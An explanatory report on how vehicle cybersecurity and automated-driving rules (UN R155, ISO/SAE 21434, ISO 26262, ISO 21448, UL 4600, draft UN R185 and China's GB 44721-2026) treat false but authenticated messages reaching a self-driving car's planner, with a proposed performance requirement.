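Experiments can't show how often anyone attacks cars on the road, and the reporting rules don't make this clear to outsiders either. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires carmakers to report to the approval authority at least once a year on their monitoring, including new attacks. It does not require anyone to publish these reports.

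NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, collects reports of incidents involving automated driving and driver assistance. In 2026 it asked to renew this programme for three years with fewer reporting requirements. An incident report can reveal an attack only if somebody recognises it. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the cause may be an ordinary detection error or a spoofed message, and investigators need detailed logs to tell which.

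Regulators are still deciding what carmakers should report under the new UN rules on automated driving systems (ADS). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would widen one reportable category from compromised safety-relevant control units to any cybersecurity threat to those units. It would also delete the entry "ADS control channel manipulated", the one that referred directly to false commands, though the wider category would probably cover most such cases.

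### How likely is an attack?

One reason to doubt the threat is that attackers need access to the car. According to Serag and colleagues, an attacker without physical access must use one of the car's existing control units. An attacker could gain physical access through the diagnostic port during a service, or through wiring behind a bumper or headlight. Changing the layout of the bus requires much longer physical access, which few people other than authorised users have.

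Attacks on sensors need equipment in the right place at the right time, and the resulting error still has to get past sensor fusion and tracking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm." Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can more easily remove the sign, and most thieves want a car that still works, so they have little reason to make it crash.

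The opposing argument is that the cars in a fleet share software, so they can all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the fleet has one about every ten days. If they all come from one shared flaw, all 1,000 cars fail together about once in 27 years. The average number of failures is the same, but emergency services could cope much more easily with the first pattern. An attacker who finds the shared flaw can also choose when the cars fail.

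Gaining remote access to a car may be easier than it seems. Researchers have reached cars through phone apps and wireless devices plugged into the diagnostic port. Serag and colleagues add that remote attackers can control the CAN hardware on many ordinary control units to a degree that once required special equipment. Some published defences appear effective only because their designers assumed a weaker attacker. Availability, meaning that messages keep arriving, is particularly exposed. Of the 107 defence papers in the survey, only 5 focus mainly on protecting it.

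Outsiders also can't test most commercial systems thoroughly. Wang and colleagues found the weakness in one car's stop-sign recognition only by borrowing or renting cars and testing how they responded to stickers. Outside researchers can't get similar access to a driverless taxi company's internal network.

The sceptics have the better case on roadside attacks, because distance, timing and redundancy make these attacks difficult. Their case is weaker for a compromised fleet, because someone who controls an authorised program in every car doesn't have to aim a laser and only has to find the flaw once to attack the whole fleet. The likelihood of such a compromise depends on defences that the companies don't disclose, so it can't be reliably estimated from published research.

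### UN Regulation 155

Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from VicOne, which sells automotive security products. To sell a model where the regulation applies, a carmaker needs type approval, an official decision that the model meets the requirements. It also needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years.

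False messages appear several times in the regulation's list of threats, which includes spoofed messages from other vehicles and satellites, "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", and "Malicious internal (e.g. CAN) messages". It also covers sensor interference and messages sent at a high enough rate to cause faults in a control unit. Carmakers must consider every threat on the list, and the authority must refuse approval if they haven't.

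The regulation requires the carmaker to implement "proportionate mitigations" and, before approval, to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented". The approval authority also tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. The carmaker must be able to detect attacks and supply data for investigating them.

But these tests concern the measures the carmaker chose. If the carmaker defends against false brake commands with SecOC, the authentication scheme for the CAN bus, it can show that the brakes reject a message without a valid code. The regulation's main specifications don't also require a test of whether the car stays safe when a valid sender transmits a false value.

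An authority may still ask for one. The regulation has authorities tell each other what "minimum performance levels" they adopted for each requirement, but through a secure database, so outsiders can't tell whether any authority expects evidence that a car behaves safely when it receives false but authenticated input.

A British proposal from April 2026 addresses a related weakness in UN Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) explains that the regulation makes carmakers manage risks from suppliers, but a company that operates a driverless fleet is a customer rather than a supplier. The new UN rules on automated driving let operators end automated driving remotely. If someone hacks the operator, they could send the car unauthorised requests through the operator's legitimate connection. Regulation 155 does not define how to manage that risk. The proposal would require carmakers to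 identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

Regulation 155 also requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity for a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. A document listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes the questions of what legal basis UN regulations have for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority those duties concern.

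### Faults, limitations and attacks

Engineering standards divide the causes of danger among themselves. Take a planner that receives an object list without the lorry standing in its lane.

If a hardware fault or software bug caused a car to miss a lorry, ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, applies. Under it, engineers work out how a malfunction could cause harm and design the system to prevent or control it. If every part worked as designed but the detector couldn't recognise a lorry lying on its side, ISO 21448 applies. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

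ISO/SAE 21434 applies if an attacker removed the lorry. It sets out how a company should find, assess and treat cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, but doesn't prescribe specific technical defences. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says the requirements of Regulation 155 closely match the standard.

The planner receives the same input in all three cases, and the danger is the same. A safety monitor with its own LiDAR would help in each case, provided that LiDAR could still detect the lorry. But a company that analyses each cause separately may rely on authentication to stop the attacker and on the fault being rare, and never test what the car does when the lorry is missing from the planner's input.

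UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is better suited to covering these causes together. To meet it, a company must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The argument can cover a missing lorry whatever the cause, but its value depends on which causes the company includes and how critically an assessor examines them.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

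The UN's first global rules for driverless vehicles also take the safety-case approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for them on 24 June 2026. The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can write into their own law.

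The UN Regulation, which is to be No. 185, is not yet in force, although many reports describe it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice.

The central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system must not create unreasonable risks and must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". Such a driver would not brake hard on an empty motorway because of one implausible message, so the principle could cover false input. To establish compliance, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session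 reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance threshold. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and carmakers could tune their software to pass it. Without one, however, two carmakers can both satisfy the rules with very different evidence about false messages.

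AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules remain consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and its companion regulation on software updates. The rules also require a device that records data around safety-related events. This record could help investigators trace a false message if it includes the inputs the planner received as well as the car's movements.

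The European Union already has rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It set them in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), without waiting for the UN.

### China and the United States

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that it replaces a recommended version from 2024 and that vehicles must comply with it to enter the market. It covers Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the car needs no human within its operating conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

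Carmakers must run simulation, field and road tests under China's standard, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). In March, before the standard's final publication, IGARR's *China* (2026) described an assessment that covers the safety case as well as conformity tests. At the UN, China's representative said the country's national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

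One of these requirements concerns minimal risk manoeuvres. A Level 4 car must switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. To do this, the car has to detect the failure and assess its severity, but a false message that passes every check does not trigger the manoeuvre.

The United States helped draft the UN's Global Technical Regulation, but it doesn't automatically become US law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and can give notice if it finds that it can't. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* describes a separate study of how 81 existing federal safety standards apply to unusual vehicle designs, including driverless ones.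 The study addresses whether such vehicles can show compliance, not how they respond to false data.

### What the rules leave out

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to consider malicious messages, protect against the risks they identify, and test the protection. But its main specifications don't require evidence that the car behaves safely when an authorised sender supplies false content. NHTSA's outline of the UN draft and IGARR's outline of the Chinese standard don't list a test for this either. Under the safety-case rules, carmakers can supply this evidence and assessors can demand it, but whether they do depends on their judgement.

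| Rule or standard | What it requires | Where false but authenticated messages fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk assessment, mitigations and tests of those mitigations | Among the listed threats, with no set test of the car's response |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A process for managing cybersecurity risk | A risk that the company should find and treat |
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from malfunctions | Only when a fault, not an attacker, makes the content false |
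| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise without a fault | Outside its scope when an attacker is the cause |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | Depends on the company's argument and its assessor |
| UN draft Regulation 185 | Safety management, safety case and monitoring | Depends on the safety case, alongside Regulation 155 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Safety case, tests and minimal risk manoeuvres | Depends on the safety case and the choice of tests |

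A more explicit requirement could leave the choice of defence to the carmaker. For example, it could require that when any one authorised source publishes false values, the car must not leave its lane or pass a stop line by more than a metre. The carmaker would have to group all the topics that a single compromised computer could falsify. It could then meet the requirement with independent sensors, a separate monitor, lower speeds or a combination of these.

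Repeated test drives would not be enough to prove compliance. If a car passes 300 independent test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below 1%. But that figure applies only to the kinds of false message tested, and an adversary can choose others. A better measure would be the largest effect an adversary can have without raising an alarm, which Urbina and colleagues proposed for industrial plants. A carmaker could calculate that limit from its model of the car, and use test drives to check whether the model's assumptions hold on wet roads, in heavy traffic and with worn brakes.
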